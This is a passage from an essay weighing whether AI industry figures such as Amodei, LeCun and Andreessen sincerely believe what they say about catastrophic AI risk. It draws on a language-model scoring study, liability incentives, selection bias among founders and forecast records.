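A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. On safety, the model's score told the researchers practically nothing about how worried an organisation had said it was. (A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is also very reproducible.)

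Part of the reason is that the model scored how prominent a concern was, not how strong. Almost everyone who mentions safety in a submission expresses concern about it, so the model couldn't easily tell mild from strong worry. Its rights scores also matched the survey answers about explaining decisions nearly as well as the answers about rights, so it may have been picking up a general tone of concern.

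Across the three subjects combined, business associations scored one standard unit higher in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities scored 0.7 lower. This is not enough to show that businesses exaggerate their fears in public, because there were only 38 associations and 15 authorities, and the two groups may write differently.

Anyone who used a language model to compare Anthropic's essays with its internal messages would face the same difficulty, because essays and chat messages differ in many ways besides honesty. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing documents of the same type and having people score a sample by hand. They would also need to choose the model carefully, since Claude might be biased when judging the sincerity of Anthropic, the company that developed it.

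### The same tests for people who reassure

Yann LeCun has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover for about a decade, since long before he raised money for his own company in 2026. So he passes the test of consistency, though Facebook employed him for most of that time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his estimate of the probability of catastrophe below 0.01%. Alexander notes pointedly that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If running that company is a reason to doubt LeCun, running one worth $1.5 trillion is a much stronger reason to doubt Amodei, and Alexander can't use the argument against only one of them.

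People with nothing to sell also agree with much of what the optimists say. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Like the surveys about extinction, this shows that people can hold the view sincerely, but it is little evidence of whether Marc Andreessen or Jensen Huang does.

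Optimists have given up very little for their view, partly because it is hard to think of what they could give up. One possibility is that they could volunteer to be covered by a law that made developers pay for any disaster their models caused. For a disaster costing $10 billion, a company that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would expect to pay $1 million, whereas one that privately put it at 1 in 100 would expect to pay $100 million. A company that truly thought its models were safe would therefore expect the law to cost it little.

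Meta and Andreessen's firm instead opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. This is only weak evidence against them, because they also objected to the paperwork and to the effect on open models, and a company can fear expensive lawsuits over disasters it didn't cause. The offer would mean less from a small start-up, which would go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion.

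Private documents would be the most useful evidence about the optimists, who are reassuring the public as ExxonMobil did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram harmed some teenagers, a problem the company had similarly played down. No comparable documents seem to have come out about what Meta, Nvidia or Andreessen's firm privately think of catastrophic AI risk. Without such documents, outsiders have less evidence about the sincerity of the best-known optimists than about that of Amodei or Altman.

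### Sincere and still biased

Even if everyone in this dispute passed every test of sincerity, their views could still be a poor guide to the truth, because the market may have selected people whose sincere beliefs happen to be profitable.

Imagine 1,000 honest AI researchers in 2015. Eight hundred think powerful AI is too far off to matter. A hundred think it is close and so dangerous that nobody should build it. The last hundred also think it is close and dangerous, but believe the safest course is for careful people to build it first. Only the last group starts frontier companies. Ten years later, every head of a frontier company warns about the danger and believes their company should stay in the lead. Nobody has lied, but we can't infer from their agreement who was right, because people who disagreed never became heads of such companies.

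In this example, the belief that pays has two parts: that AI is dangerous, and that the speaker should build it anyway. The evidence from before Anthropic existed mostly concerns the first part. Amodei had no company to defend in 2013, so money probably didn't explain his fear. The second part is the basis of Anthropic's business. Amodei writes that the company was founded on the idea that its existence could make AI less dangerous, and that its example is more effective when it leads the industry. He may be right, but he would have a strong interest in believing this even if he were wrong.

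Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder who gave a fortune to the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar point in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Alexander's plan for careful companies to stay ahead with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the race. He finds Alexander's version wise and well-meaning, but thinks the two plans are in practice "basically the exact same thing". If he is right, Amodei's sincerity matters less than people on both sides assume, because a sincere company and a cynical one would race in much the same way until the sincere one was supposed to stop.

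We can measure bias more directly by scoring forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated progress, and so did AI experts, though by less. The heads of AI companies, who had the most money at stake, were slightly too optimistic, but they were less wrong about the speed of progress than most outsiders. Someone who read an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

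That record covers a short period of unusually fast progress, which would have favoured anyone inclined to predict it. It also concerns what AI can do, while the warnings are about whether people can control it. An executive could be right about the first and wrong about the second. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He could make that promise easier to judge by saying in advance which test results or incidents would convince him, and by letting someone without shares in the company decide whether they had occurred.
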